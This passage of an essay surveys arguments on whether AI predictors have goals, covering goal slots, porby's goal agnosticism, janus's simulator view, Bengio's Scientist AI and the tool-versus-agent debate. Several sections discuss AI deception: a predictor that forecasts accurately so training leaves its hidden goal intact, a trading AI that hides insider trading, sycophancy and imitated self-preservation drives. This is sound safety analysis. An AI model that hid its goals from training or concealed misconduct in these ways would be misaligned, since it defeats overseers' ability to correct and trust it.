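Some people doubt that a working mind would have a separate part for its goal. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked scenarios in which an AI that is supposed to make people happy does something monstrous, such as putting everyone on an intravenous drip. He argued that these scenarios assume a design he called Canonical Logical AI. In this design, symbols stand for things in the world, reasoning connects them into statements, and a separate motivation module contains goal statements and an expected utility function. The workshop machine isn't strictly a logical AI, but its motivation is separate in the same way.

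His alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which a machine is made of many simple elements, many of which mean nothing on their own. The elements adjust to each other to satisfy a large number of weak constraints, which are preferences that others can outweigh. Loosemore expected motivation to work by the same mechanism as thought. A tendency to make paperclips would exist alongside thousands of others, such as tendencies to avoid waste and to listen when people object, and context would determine which prevailed. There would be no single statement of the goal that someone could replace or get catastrophically wrong.

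Loosemore supported his design by counting the systems that function at or near a human level. He counted about seven billion people, whom he classed as swarm relaxation intelligences, and no logical AIs. This was a fair point against assuming that all future AIs would be logical ones, and the neural networks that developers build today have more in common with his second design. But the count doesn't show that a mind with spread-out motivation resists a new goal. People have minds of this kind, and a new employee can take on the goal of making paperclips on her first morning. Her other motives will stop her from turning the town into paperclips, which supports Loosemore's view that such minds are safer. But that depends on what her motives are, and another mind with the same structure might not have them.

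Giving a learning machine a chosen goal is also difficult in practice. *GPT x Paperclip Maximizer* presents this as a dilemma. Suppose developers want GPT-3, an early large language model, always to portray humans favourably. Before training, the model has no concept of a human, so they can't state the goal in terms it could use. After training, it may have the concept, but nobody understands how its 175 billion parameters work together well enough to add the goal. The essay suggests that developers can only apply "pressures", such as a filter that blocks certain negative words near the word "human". Pressures make a behaviour more likely without forcing it, as hunger does with eating.

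If the dilemma is real, it counts against the built-in claim as much as the add-later claim, because its first half is that developers can't put the goal in at the beginning, as the built-in claim requires. But developers may have an indirect route. Evolution gave animals some simple drives and an ability to learn. Animals mostly survive and have offspring, though none of them starts life with a concept of reproduction. Developers could likewise choose simple rewards and suitable experiences, and let the machine acquire its final goal as it learns. The machine might well acquire a different goal from the one they intended, just as humans evolved drives that led to reproduction but then invented contraception.

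In principle, this route could lead to as many goals as direct programming. It probably favours goals that are easy to specify from the start, such as gaining knowledge or control, over goals that depend on a learned concept such as a paperclip. An accidental paperclip maximiser would then be unlikely, though an accidental maximiser of something simpler might be just as dangerous.

### The dispute over a goal slot

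Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, calls the two pictures clean and messy. In the clean picture, an AI has a "goal slot" and a goal-pursuing engine, which includes its world model and its ability to reason about means and ends. Training could change the goal in the slot, and the engine would smoothly start to pursue the new one. In the messy picture, behaviour that looks goal-directed comes from a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires, and the AI's goals can't be neatly separated from its capabilities.

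Carlsmith expects real systems to fall somewhere between the two, as people do. People can reason about how to do an unfamiliar task and often do a decent job on the first attempt, so they have something like a reusable engine. But a good bond trader also relies on rules of thumb that would fail if she switched to cryptocurrency. Pressure to handle many different situations favours explicit reasoning, while pressure to be fast in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb. Even very advanced AIs will have limited resources and experience, so he thinks some messiness will probably remain.

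Messiness makes a late change of goal harder in two ways. First, training might have to alter the AI's tastes and patterns of attention as well as whatever represents its goal, and a small change might bring no immediate benefit. Second, the AI might be worse at pursuing the new goal. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people applying to work on a factory farm. One loves the work, and the other is an animal rights advocate who intends to donate his wages. The advocate will probably do the job worse however hard he tries, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. Similarly, an AI with habits from years of careful nursing might be bad at maximising paperclips for some time after it acquired that goal.

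Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They reject what they call goal realism, the view that an AI's goals are a basic cause of its behaviour. They instead defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that talk of its goal is a convenient way for people to summarise them. They quote Millidge on the drawbacks of separation and add that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. Belrose later explained that this was a fallback argument. The essay mainly argued against inferring how likely we are to get a scheming AI from the number of possible scheming AIs.

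The observation about training doesn't prove that the goal must shape the whole system. Natural selection works on whole organisms, yet it produced hearts and lungs, which are distinct enough for surgeons to transplant. Training a network as a whole might likewise produce separate parts inside it if those parts are useful for many tasks. One can also be a reductionist about goals without reducing them to behaviour. A thermostat's setting is just a physical arrangement, but it explains what the thermostat does, and turning the dial changes the setting.

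Belrose and Pope also argue that we may learn little about how an AI behaves from an explicit goal inside it. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans. A second network scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. If the language model proposes an enormous number of plans, the system will find ones that exploit quirks in the scoring, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room forever instead of operating. But they see no reason to expect the system to blackmail the hospital's administrator.

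This is a good objection to calling any component with a score a goal. But the example depends on a scoring network that has learned only the surface features of past plans. If the system scored plans with a predictor that could forecast actual lawsuits, an effective way to prevent them would score well whether or not it resembled any past plan. Never operating would then score well, since it is a fairly effective way to avoid lawsuits over operations. It is the kind of literal solution people worry about with paperclip maximisers, even if it involves no cunning.

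*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence about how trained agents take on a second goal. Its agents learned to pursue goals with features such as a colour and a shape, and some were then trained on another goal. The experimenters used Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess, to measure how strongly an agent favoured each feature. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the new feature much less than they would have if the goals had shared nothing. An agent that had learned to seek red crosses and then red arrows might thus care a lot about red and very little about arrows. The order of the goals also mattered when they shared a feature.

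So a new goal didn't simply replace the old one in these agents. Tasks with coloured shapes are far simpler than running paperclip factories, but the result fits the messy picture. It is evidence against the expectation that retraining an agent will give it exactly the intended goal. It is weaker evidence against the add-later design, because these agents had already learned to pursue something, while a predictor has never pursued anything outside itself.

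Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact to measure, so looking inside more networks may not settle the dispute. One existing definition says that a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it maximises that function. They apply this definition to a mouse that walks towards some cheese. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. Looking inside the mouse doesn't solve the problem, because researchers still have to decide which goals to look for and how finely to distinguish them. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system.

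They are right that a goal's exact content can be unclear, but often the uncertainty doesn't matter much. A machine that wants steel paperclips and one that wants any paperclips would both empty the world's iron mines. Whether networks develop slots on their own matters for predicting what ordinary training will produce, but engineers can also add a slot deliberately, as in the workshop machine.

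### From expensive to impossible

The argument from search seems compatible with Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. A machine trained throughout on making paperclips has good guidance for making them, and the same is true of stamps. The argument suggests that switching late from one goal to the other is harder, but it gives no reason to think paperclips are a worse goal than stamps.

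*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that pursuing paperclips in particular would handicap an AI. It builds on Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", the idea that an agent's values don't separate neatly from its beliefs, so some of its values change as it learns. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep translating between its best theory of physics and the human notion of a piece of bent wire. It would also have to resist changes that made it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. These burdens are part of the essay's case that such machines are likely to lose to rivals that value intelligence itself.

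The essay doesn't estimate the size of this disadvantage, which may be tiny, since a machine that can run an economy needs some concept of a paperclip anyway. The essay also concedes that a machine with a stupid goal might win early and suppress its rivals before a small disadvantage had time to matter.

If the case in this section is sound, it gives some support to people who find the built-in claim reassuring. Companies that want a cheap machine for a single job will often train all of it for that job, and changing a setting won't turn such a machine into a competent paperclip maximiser. But companies also want AIs that can do many jobs and adapt to new ones. Carlsmith regards this demand as one of the strongest reasons to expect AIs with flexible reasoning. The more customers pay for that flexibility, the easier it becomes for someone else to make the same machine pursue paperclips.

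It would take a much stronger argument to show that a paperclip maximiser is impossible without early attention to paperclips. Needing a lot of resources rules a design out only if its builders could never obtain them, and a planner that learns its guidance after it is given the goal doesn't have to check every plan. A defender of the built-in claim would need to show that such guidance can't be learned late, and people seem to be a counterexample. A woman who takes over a paperclip factory at fifty can learn within a few years which machines to buy and which orders to refuse, although nobody who raised or taught her was thinking about paperclips. She may be doing it only for the money, but her planning would be the same either way, as in Yudkowsky's example of the aliens.

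## The case that a predictor can have no goal

Suppose the paperclip workshop has records for 100 nights, and a press jammed on 20 of them. Developers use the records to train a predictor that forecasts jams, and they score it by log loss. This is the penalty −ln p from the training of language models, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. If the predictor gives a jam the same probability q every night, its average loss is

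L(q) = −0.2 ln q − 0.8 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 0.64 when q is 0.05. It is lowest, at 0.50, when q is 0.2, the share of nights on which a press jammed. A forecast that is too high or too low increases the loss. To get below 0.50, the predictor has to learn more about jams. Suppose the wire was damp on 20 nights, with 16 jams, and dry on the other 80, with 4 jams. A predictor that forecasts 80% for damp nights and 5% for dry ones has a loss of 0.26.

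A machine that could sabotage the presses could also make its forecasts come true. If it caused a jam every night and forecast one with 99% confidence, its loss on those nights would be only 0.01. But the developers compute the loss on the 100 nights in the records, which no machine can change. Forecasting a jam with 99% confidence on those nights gives a loss of 3.69, which is worse than that of a forecast made with no information.

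The same holds for any predictor that developers train on fixed data. Write θ for the numbers inside the predictor that training adjusts, and yᵢ for the recorded outcome in situation xᵢ. The loss over N records is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Changing θ changes the forecasts p_θ but not the outcomes yᵢ. Training searches for small changes in θ that lower L, and these can lower it only by making the forecasts fit the records better. Training therefore rewards accuracy and does not reward changing the world, though this may no longer hold if developers train the predictor on events that its own forecasts affected.

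So training on records doesn't reward a predictor for wanting to influence events. It might still accidentally produce a predictor that wants to, so people who think a predictor can have no goal need some reason to expect that it won't.

### Goal agnosticism

The *FAQ* on goal agnosticism, by the pseudonymous writer porby, sets two conditions for calling a system goal agnostic. The system must have no unconditional preferences about the world outside it, and randomly sampling its behaviour must have a negligible chance of producing a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. "Negligible" here means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic fingerprint.

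Given the start of a chess game between two masters, a predictor may produce moves that someone who wanted to win would play, but given a game that someone is trying to lose, it may produce terrible moves. In each case it shows a preference about the board, but that preference is not unconditional, because it depends on the input. In porby's more technical version, the system is best described as an agent whose utility function gives value only to producing the right output for each input. Such an agent already controls everything it values, so it has no reason to interfere with anything else.

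To show why he needs the condition about random samples, porby imagines a machine with a switch. If the switch is set to the left, the machine is InertBot, which does nothing, and if it is set to the right, the machine is DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The combined machine has no unconditional preferences, because its preferences depend on the switch, but it is not safe. He compares a broad language model to a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which is DevilBot. The number is only illustrative. The comparison also covers only reaching DevilBot by accident, and someone searching for it would be much more likely to find it.

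According to Porby, a goal-agnostic predictor isn't directly optimising for any goal in the world, so it differs from an optimiser whose goal anyone can swap, such as the workshop machine. A reader suggested that a planning program with an empty slot for its scoring rule might also qualify as goal agnostic. Porby thought a version of it might, but pointed out that such a program works on states of the world by default, unlike a base model. Whether a system is goal agnostic also depends on where one draws its boundary. Porby grants that a thermostat by itself is goal agnostic in an uninteresting way, but a thermostat set to 72 degrees is not. Likewise, the workshop's predictor can be goal agnostic even though the machine as a whole optimises for paperclips.

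Training would produce a system like this because it strengthens a preference only where that preference improves prediction. Suppose developers train a predictor on the games of two players, one who plays chess and one who plays antichess, in which the aim is to lose all of one's pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects the predictor's forecasts for ordinary chess, it will give high probabilities to moves that the chess player didn't make. Its training loss will rise, and training will weaken the preference's effect on those forecasts. In antichess games the same preference lowers the training loss, so training strengthens it there. The predictor ends up with preferences that depend on which game it is predicting.

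The training data could also include players of other games, novels, computer programs and logs from physics experiments. The more varied the data, the fewer preferences could help predict all of it. Porby concludes that, with broad enough data, an unconditional preference has effectively no chance of developing step by step within the range of the training data.

This is a good argument about preferences that would cause errors, but it is weaker for preferences that nearly everyone in the data shares. Porby accepts that a perfect predictor of one human would not be goal agnostic, because humans have preferences about the world. He also accepts that training on all humans might leave a predictor with whatever goals all humans share, and he is fairly comfortable with that. But most people want to stay alive and have some control over their circumstances, and those preferences would be among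 the most worrying in a powerful machine. Program outputs and physics logs would help dilute them, but people wrote most of the text that language models learn from.

### A simulator and its characters

In 2022 another pseudonymous writer, janus, described language models in a way that closely fits porby's definition. Janus argued that GPT-3, then a recent language model, was a simulator, a rule that produces the next piece of text from the text so far, much as the laws of physics produce the next state of the world from the present one. Researchers had expected advanced AIs to be agents with goals of their own, genies that carry out orders, or oracles, and janus argued that GPT-3 was none of these.

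The rule can produce characters that have goals without having those goals itself. If a story opens with a villain planning a robbery, the model will continue with a villain who wants money. If the next story is about a gardener, the model will no longer write about the robbery. Similarly, the laws of physics have produced people who want to kill, but that doesn't mean the laws have that goal.

Janus describes a user who asked a model a question and got a poor answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it, and the answer was much better. The model could have produced the better answer the first time, but it was only continuing a text. An oracle trying to be helpful would presumably have given its best answer straight away.

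A simulator could therefore write the part of a paperclip maximiser without itself having the goal of making paperclips. This is only mildly comforting, because the character's plans can do real damage if somebody connects the model's output to a factory. A literal reading of a request for the best possible way to obtain paperclips might also lead the model to simulate such a character when nobody had asked for one.

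Where the character does its thinking also matters. If the model produces the character one word at a time, people can read the plan as it develops and stop the program, but they would see only the result if a model could work out a whole scheming character while computing a single word. A GPT-style model computes each word in a fixed number of steps, which limits how much of a character can fit, but larger models have more room.

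### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also wants a predictor without goals, but he trusts imitation much less than porby does. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a model trained to imitate people plausibly picks up human drives such as self-preservation. They think rewarding a model for answers people like then makes matters worse, because it trains the model on the effects of its outputs. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, blames this kind of training for sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to flatter their users.

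Their alternative is called Scientist AI. The first version, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), has a world model that generates causal theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions from those theories. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of affordances (roughly, the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. They want to make the system as intelligent as possible while limiting its affordances and goal-directedness.

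In the 2026 design, everything the system learns from has to be a statement that is true or false, so the developers need a program that rewrites ordinary text in that form. Suppose a supplier's brochure claims that its wire never snaps. The program records that the brochure made this claim in March, which is true even if the wire does snap. Bengio and colleagues call this a communication act. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as plain facts. A query about what the brochure claims is therefore worded differently from a query about whether the wire snaps, and the system can give them different answers.

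The central part, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability of a statement y given some context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the fixed set of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any evidence. The prior is broad and might, for example, favour causal theories with short descriptions. The training objective has to be zero if the Predictor matches Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. This makes the ideal Predictor's answers depend on the evidence and the prior, and on nothing else. They can still be wrong if the evidence is poor.

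Another learned part, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could explain a record. When the record is a claim somebody made, the Explainer must include the claim itself among these statements. For the brochure, it might propose both that the wire never snaps and that the supplier exaggerates. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the statements help explain the records. Bengio and colleagues expect this to teach the Predictor what is true as well as what people tend to write.

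The Explainer can also improve answers after training. Suppose the Predictor gives a 30% chance that the supplier is honest. It gives tonight's wire a 1% chance of snapping if the supplier is honest and a 20% chance if not. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.2, or about a 14% chance that the wire snaps. Anyone who doubts the answer can check the statements and probabilities behind it.

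Finally, ordinary code called the Scaffold decides which answers to release. It uses the Predictor as a Guardrail, which estimates how likely a specific harm is if the system answers and if it doesn't. Suppose the estimates are 1% and 0.1%. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are about −4.6 and −6.9, so answering raises them by 2.3. If the threshold for this increase is 1, the Scaffold withholds the answer. Any choice the system makes based on consequences is supposed to happen in this code, which people can inspect.

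### Why its designers expect no agency

Bengio and colleagues require training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that developers may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have, or for the effects the developers expect or want them to have. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes. It also excludes subtler methods, such as saving several versions during training, trying each on real users and keeping the one that does best. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, but developers can't use those forecasts as a training signal. If people later observe the effects, they can add them to the records for a new training run.

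This removes the direct incentive for a Predictor to steer the world, but training could still land on a dangerous one by luck. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the probability. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the Guardrail in place, would make some serious harm more likely than a set limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training has favoured some over others, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Then, at every step of training,

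P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If dangerous Predictors make up a billionth of the worst band, and training multiplies their share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind need many errors that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the Guardrail misses the danger on 20 separate queries. If it had an independent 50% chance of missing the danger on each query, it would miss all 20 about once in a million attempts. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says more generally that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

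But a neural network's errors aren't independent, because the same machinery answers every query. A single fault, such as a tendency to underestimate harm whenever a certain company is involved, could cause all 20 misses. The formula allows for this, since R counts whatever Predictors are actually dangerous, but then R may be much larger than the coin tosses suggest. The theorem doesn't establish that R or C is small, and Bengio and colleagues argue for that more informally. Belrose and Pope's warning about counting possible scheming AIs applies to counting harmless Predictors too. C is meant to account for which Predictors training favours, so the argument depends heavily on it.

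The design also isn't ready to build. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the program that rewrites the data, but no finished algorithm. Their guarantee compares the Predictor with the best conclusions one could draw from the data, but those conclusions may overlook a real danger. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. They don't want to start from an existing language model, though they suggest that fine-tuning one this way could provide some evidence for the approach. They argue in detail that developers could train a powerful predictor without giving it anything to want, and their argument shows that the idea is coherent and perhaps promising.

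### Is low loss a goal?

One might object that all these predictors do have the goal of low loss. Training pushes them towards it, and a very good predictor behaves just as it would if it wanted to predict well.

But a system need not pursue the objective it was trained on. A factory adjusts bathroom scales until they give accurate weights, but the scales don't then try to weigh more people or stop anyone from using them incorrectly. Porby makes the same distinction between a system that performs Bayesian inference (updating probabilities in light of evidence) and one that wants to perform it. The second might try to do as much inference as possible, and in the extreme case would convert everything within its reach into computers.

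To tell the difference, the *FAQ* recommends asking whether a predictor makes predictions in order to improve the accuracy of its later ones. A language model writing text can do this only by favouring words that make the rest of the text easier to predict.

Suppose that after a certain opening, the stories in the training data continue with rain 60% of the time and snow 40% of the time, and that the snow stories are more predictable from then on. A model that is merely accurate will write about snow in 40% of its own stories. A model with the goal of predicting well might write about snow in 90% of them. But during training, the next words come from the recorded stories whatever the model forecasts. Giving snow a probability of 90% raises the average loss on that word from 0.67 to 1.42 without making the later words any easier to predict. Training therefore works against steering stories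 toward predictable text.

A different training method could reward a model for influencing what it predicts. Suppose developers let the model write whole stories, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for the total number of words it predicted correctly. Writing about snow would then increase its reward, and so would repeating the same word. Someone could describe both models as "trained to predict well", but training would reward only the second for learning to influence the text.

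This suggests testing for forecasts that are biased in ways that would help the predictor later. The test is far from perfect, because gaps in the model's knowledge also cause bias, and a harmful bias might be too small to notice or might appear only on inputs that nobody thought to try.

The reply also doesn't rule out a predictor that wants something in the world and understands that it is being trained. Such a predictor might forecast the records accurately so that training doesn't change its goal. Its loss would be as low as that of a predictor with no goal, because log loss can't penalise a goal that never affects a forecast.

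Porby answers that such a predictor would have to develop somehow, and that its desires would cause errors, which training would correct, long before it was clever enough to hide them. He thinks the most probable way for this to fail is that the predictor develops a general-purpose optimiser inside itself, because one is useful for many kinds of forecast. The optimiser's target then shifts from accurate prediction to something else, with accurate prediction as a means, too quickly for training to push it back. Porby strongly doubts that such an optimiser would develop, that its target would shift so fast, and that it would predict as well as before with a more complicated task. But he concedes that much depends on the design. A network that can do a lot of computation between input and output leaves more room for hidden goals than today's language models, which he thinks are tightly constrained.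 Even a predictor without hidden desires has to choose what to compute, and some people think this alone gives it goals.

### Building an agent from a predictor

Even if porby is right, the machines that people build around a goal-agnostic predictor will usually have goals. He concedes that the final agent will almost certainly not be goal agnostic, but he sees the predictor as a foundation for building it. Because the predictor can interpret what people mean, builders can use it to help specify what the agent should do, and they can correct their mistakes before giving the agent much power.

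Scientist AI faces similar pressure. In a 2026 interview with Bengio, Robert Wiblin says the main practical objection until recently was that "the world wants agents" and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio now believes he can turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. Critics doubt the method would be as solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. The proof in the 2026 paper covers only the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues say that a system containing it may be an agent.

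Porby hopes that self-interest will keep people from using the worst designs. A strong optimiser with a badly specified goal tends to do something its owner didn't want, so it is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. This probably deters some companies, but a reader gave him the example of a trading firm whose AI maximises profits by insider trading. If the AI hides the evidence, the firm gets exactly what it wanted and other people are harmed. Porby expects failures like this to show up early and make careless companies more careful, but he doesn't claim this guarantees safety. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30%, and attributed most of it to misuse.

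Another critic liked porby's theory but thought his path to safe AI was "not robust to human temptation". If it is easy to turn a goal-agnostic AI into one with goals, and whoever does so stands to gain enormous power or wealth, somebody will do it. The critic thought a secret, carefully supervised research group might follow porby's plan successfully, but a collection of companies and individual researchers would almost certainly stray from it. Once one of them did, the good behaviour of the others might not prevent a catastrophe.

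## The case that every capable predictor has goals

If every capable predictor already had goals, it wouldn't matter much that people are tempted to add them. Philosophers of science, AI researchers and neuroscientists have all given reasons to think that prediction and goals can't be separated. But they don't all mean the same thing by a goal, and some of their arguments have little to do with whether a predictor has goals for the world outside it.

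### Deciding which errors matter

Before developers can train a predictor of press jams, somebody has to decide that jams are worth predicting. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner considered similar arguments about science, such as that choosing a problem to work on is already a value judgement. He thought these arguments "utterly too frail", because a critic can reply that such choices come before the science and aren't part of it. Likewise, choosing to forecast jams instead of power cuts doesn't put a preference into the forecasts.

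Rudner's own argument was about accepting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

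Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and not accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine, which might be for children or for pet monkeys. Suppose that tests make it 99% probable that the batch contains no active virus. Let throwing away a good batch cost 1, and let using a bad batch cost K. If p is the probability that the batch is good, using it has the lower expected cost when

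p > K / (K + 1)

Suppose the scientist estimates a 99% chance that the batch is safe. If K is 9 for monkeys, the threshold is 90%, and the vet should use the batch. If K is 10,000 for children, the threshold is 99.99%, and the doctor shouldn't. Reporting the 99% helps both of them, while simply declaring the batch safe or unsafe would let one of them down. This is the add-later design with people in place of programs. The scientist predicts, and the doctor and the vet each supply their own utility function.

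Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis is 99% probable has accepted another hypothesis, about that probability, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including that it looked nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

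The philosopher Heather Douglas later took Rudner's side in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, arguing that estimating the uncertainty only pushes the value judgement back a level, because someone still has to decide whether the estimate is reliable enough. She also finds value judgements in the data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats different doses of dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer there was. Anyone judging a doubtful slide risks encouraging needless regulation by calling it cancerous, or endangering people's health by not doing so. One re-evaluation, sponsored by industry, helped to weaken water standards in Maine.

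Jeffrey's answer to the regress seems stronger for machines than for scientists, since a machine can output a probability of 0.99 without accepting anything. But Douglas's point about data applies directly to machines. If a press stutters for two seconds and recovers, a foreman who worries about injuries may record a jam, while one who worries about his bonus may not. A predictor trained on these records will forecast what the foreman tends to record.

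Values also affect what a network learns when it is too small to be accurate about everything. Developers might count errors on nights when people are in the workshop ten times as heavily as errors on nights when it is empty. A small network would then become more accurate about the nights when people are there, while a large enough network with enough data would learn the right probabilities for both kinds of night.

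Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion by generalising his assumption about how scientists must report their results. The point applies to a machine that answers in words, which has to describe a 14% chance that a wire will snap as "unlikely" or as "a real risk". The people who trained the machine have influenced which phrase it uses, perhaps without thinking about which mistake would be worse.

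So people's values affect what a predictor learns and how it reports what it has learned. This gives the predictor a goal only in the sense of a training objective, which it need not pursue. The makers need to think about paperclips when making these choices only if they want forecasts about paperclips.

A predictor also needs assumptions that don't come from its data. Suppose it started by treating every possible sequence of jams and quiet nights as equally probable. After 100 quiet nights, half of the sequences that fit the records would have a jam on night 101, so its forecast of a jam would still be 50%, and more data would never change that. To learn anything, a predictor has to favour some patterns from the start, as AIXI favours short programs.

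Somebody has to choose these assumptions. Jeffrey noted that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap treated how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis as a matter of logic, but described choosing a function to measure that support as a practical decision. Still, a predictor that favours simple patterns expects the world to be simple, which is different from wanting it to be, just as a farmer can expect a drought without wanting one.

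### Choosing what to compute

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would do best by some measure, but a tool only reports the result, while an agent acts on it.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools, partly because agents learn better. Learning involves many choices, such as which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a hard question, which examples to study and which experiments to run. Gwern counts all these choices as actions. If he is right, a predictor that makes such choices well is already something of an agent.

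Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a press jams whenever the humidity is above some threshold between 0% and 100%, and developers want to find the threshold to within a tenth of a percentage point. With readings taken at random humidities, they would need on the order of 1,000. A system that can choose its own tests would need about ten, because it could start at 50%, go on to 25% or 75% depending on the result, and keep halving the range. For simple problems like this, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

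Sometimes a learner can hardly make progress without choosing its own actions. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains few or no successes to learn from. An arm that can try its best guess and improve on it will make progress. Gwern also points out that records of human experts lack examples of the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a predictor that learned from those records may do badly when something unusual happens. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

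Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always just answer questions, provided it can learn when not to act. This doesn't show that a merely excellent predictor has to be an agent. AlphaGo is also an awkward example, since playing itself made it better at winning, which isn't the same as predicting what human players will do.

But choosing what to compute may not require preferences about the outside world. To pick its next humidity test, a system could calculate how many bits of uncertainty about the threshold each test would remove, then choose the test that removes the most. A test at 50% humidity is equally likely to produce a jam or not, so it is worth one bit. A test at 1% humidity will almost certainly not produce a jam, so it is worth only about 0.08 bits. This system has a goal in the sense that its code contains an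 explicit target, but the target is its own uncertainty after the next test, and its only options are the tests on its list.

If the system picks from stored records, its choices barely affect anything outside the computer. If it can order tests in the workshop, it will jam a press now and then. If someone rewrote the rule so that the system planned months ahead and could use any means of reducing its uncertainty, it might try to get more sensors and computers, and to stop people opening the windows. It would then prefer some states of the workshop to others, as a means of learning, even though nobody gave it a goal about the workshop. The danger comes from how far ahead the system plans and what it can choose from. A good predictor may need a rule for picking from stored records without needing one that lets it plan months ahead and use any means.

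Developers can also make many of the choices themselves. They select the text that a language model learns from, and the model only controls which parts of that text it attends to as it makes each prediction. Models trained this way have become very capable. They might have learned more from less text if they had selected it themselves, but Gwern concedes that systems that make more of these choices are harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

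Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky was mainly about what "report the result" means. A program that recommends a protein can't show its user all the reasoning behind the recommendation, any more than a chess program can usefully show someone billions of sequences of moves, so it has to select an explanation. If it selects the one it predicts will have the best effect on the user, it is choosing actions for their effects on a person, which the tool was supposed to avoid.

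In one example from the debate, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program replies, accurately, that he will soon die in pain. It has predicted that he will then kill himself, and it counts this as getting rid of the disease at no cost. In the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a defender of tools objected that this program is still built like an agent, because a tool would tend to separate finding the answer from deciding how to present it.

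That seems right, and a predictor that only outputs probabilities involves no choice about how to present its answers. But people may not want such a predictor. The more complicated the answers become, the more people will ask for explanations, and then developers will have to decide how the system selects them.

*Tools want to become agents* argues instead that if someone asks a tool for the best plan using all available resources, the plan may well be to let the AI act on its own, since the AI is one of those resources. A predictor could correctly forecast that the workshop would make more paperclips with the predictor in charge. But this forecast doesn't show that the predictor wants to be in charge, just as a doctor can say that surgery would work best without wanting to operate. If the owner takes the advice, the owner is the one who turns the tool into an agent.

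### Goals as predictions

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed a theory called active inference, in which acting is a way of making predictions come true. When the brain's prediction differs from its sensory input, the brain can reduce the difference by changing the prediction or by moving the body so that the prediction becomes accurate. On this view, someone raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm, and wanting lunch is, roughly, predicting that one will have eaten. If goals are just predictions, it seems that a system couldn't have predictions without having goals.

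The theory measures how unexpected a sensation is by its surprise, −ln p, which is also the penalty used to train predictors. This leads to the dark-room problem. Hardly anything unexpected happens in a dark, silent room, so an animal that wanted to minimise surprise should apparently find one and stay there, but animals don't do this.

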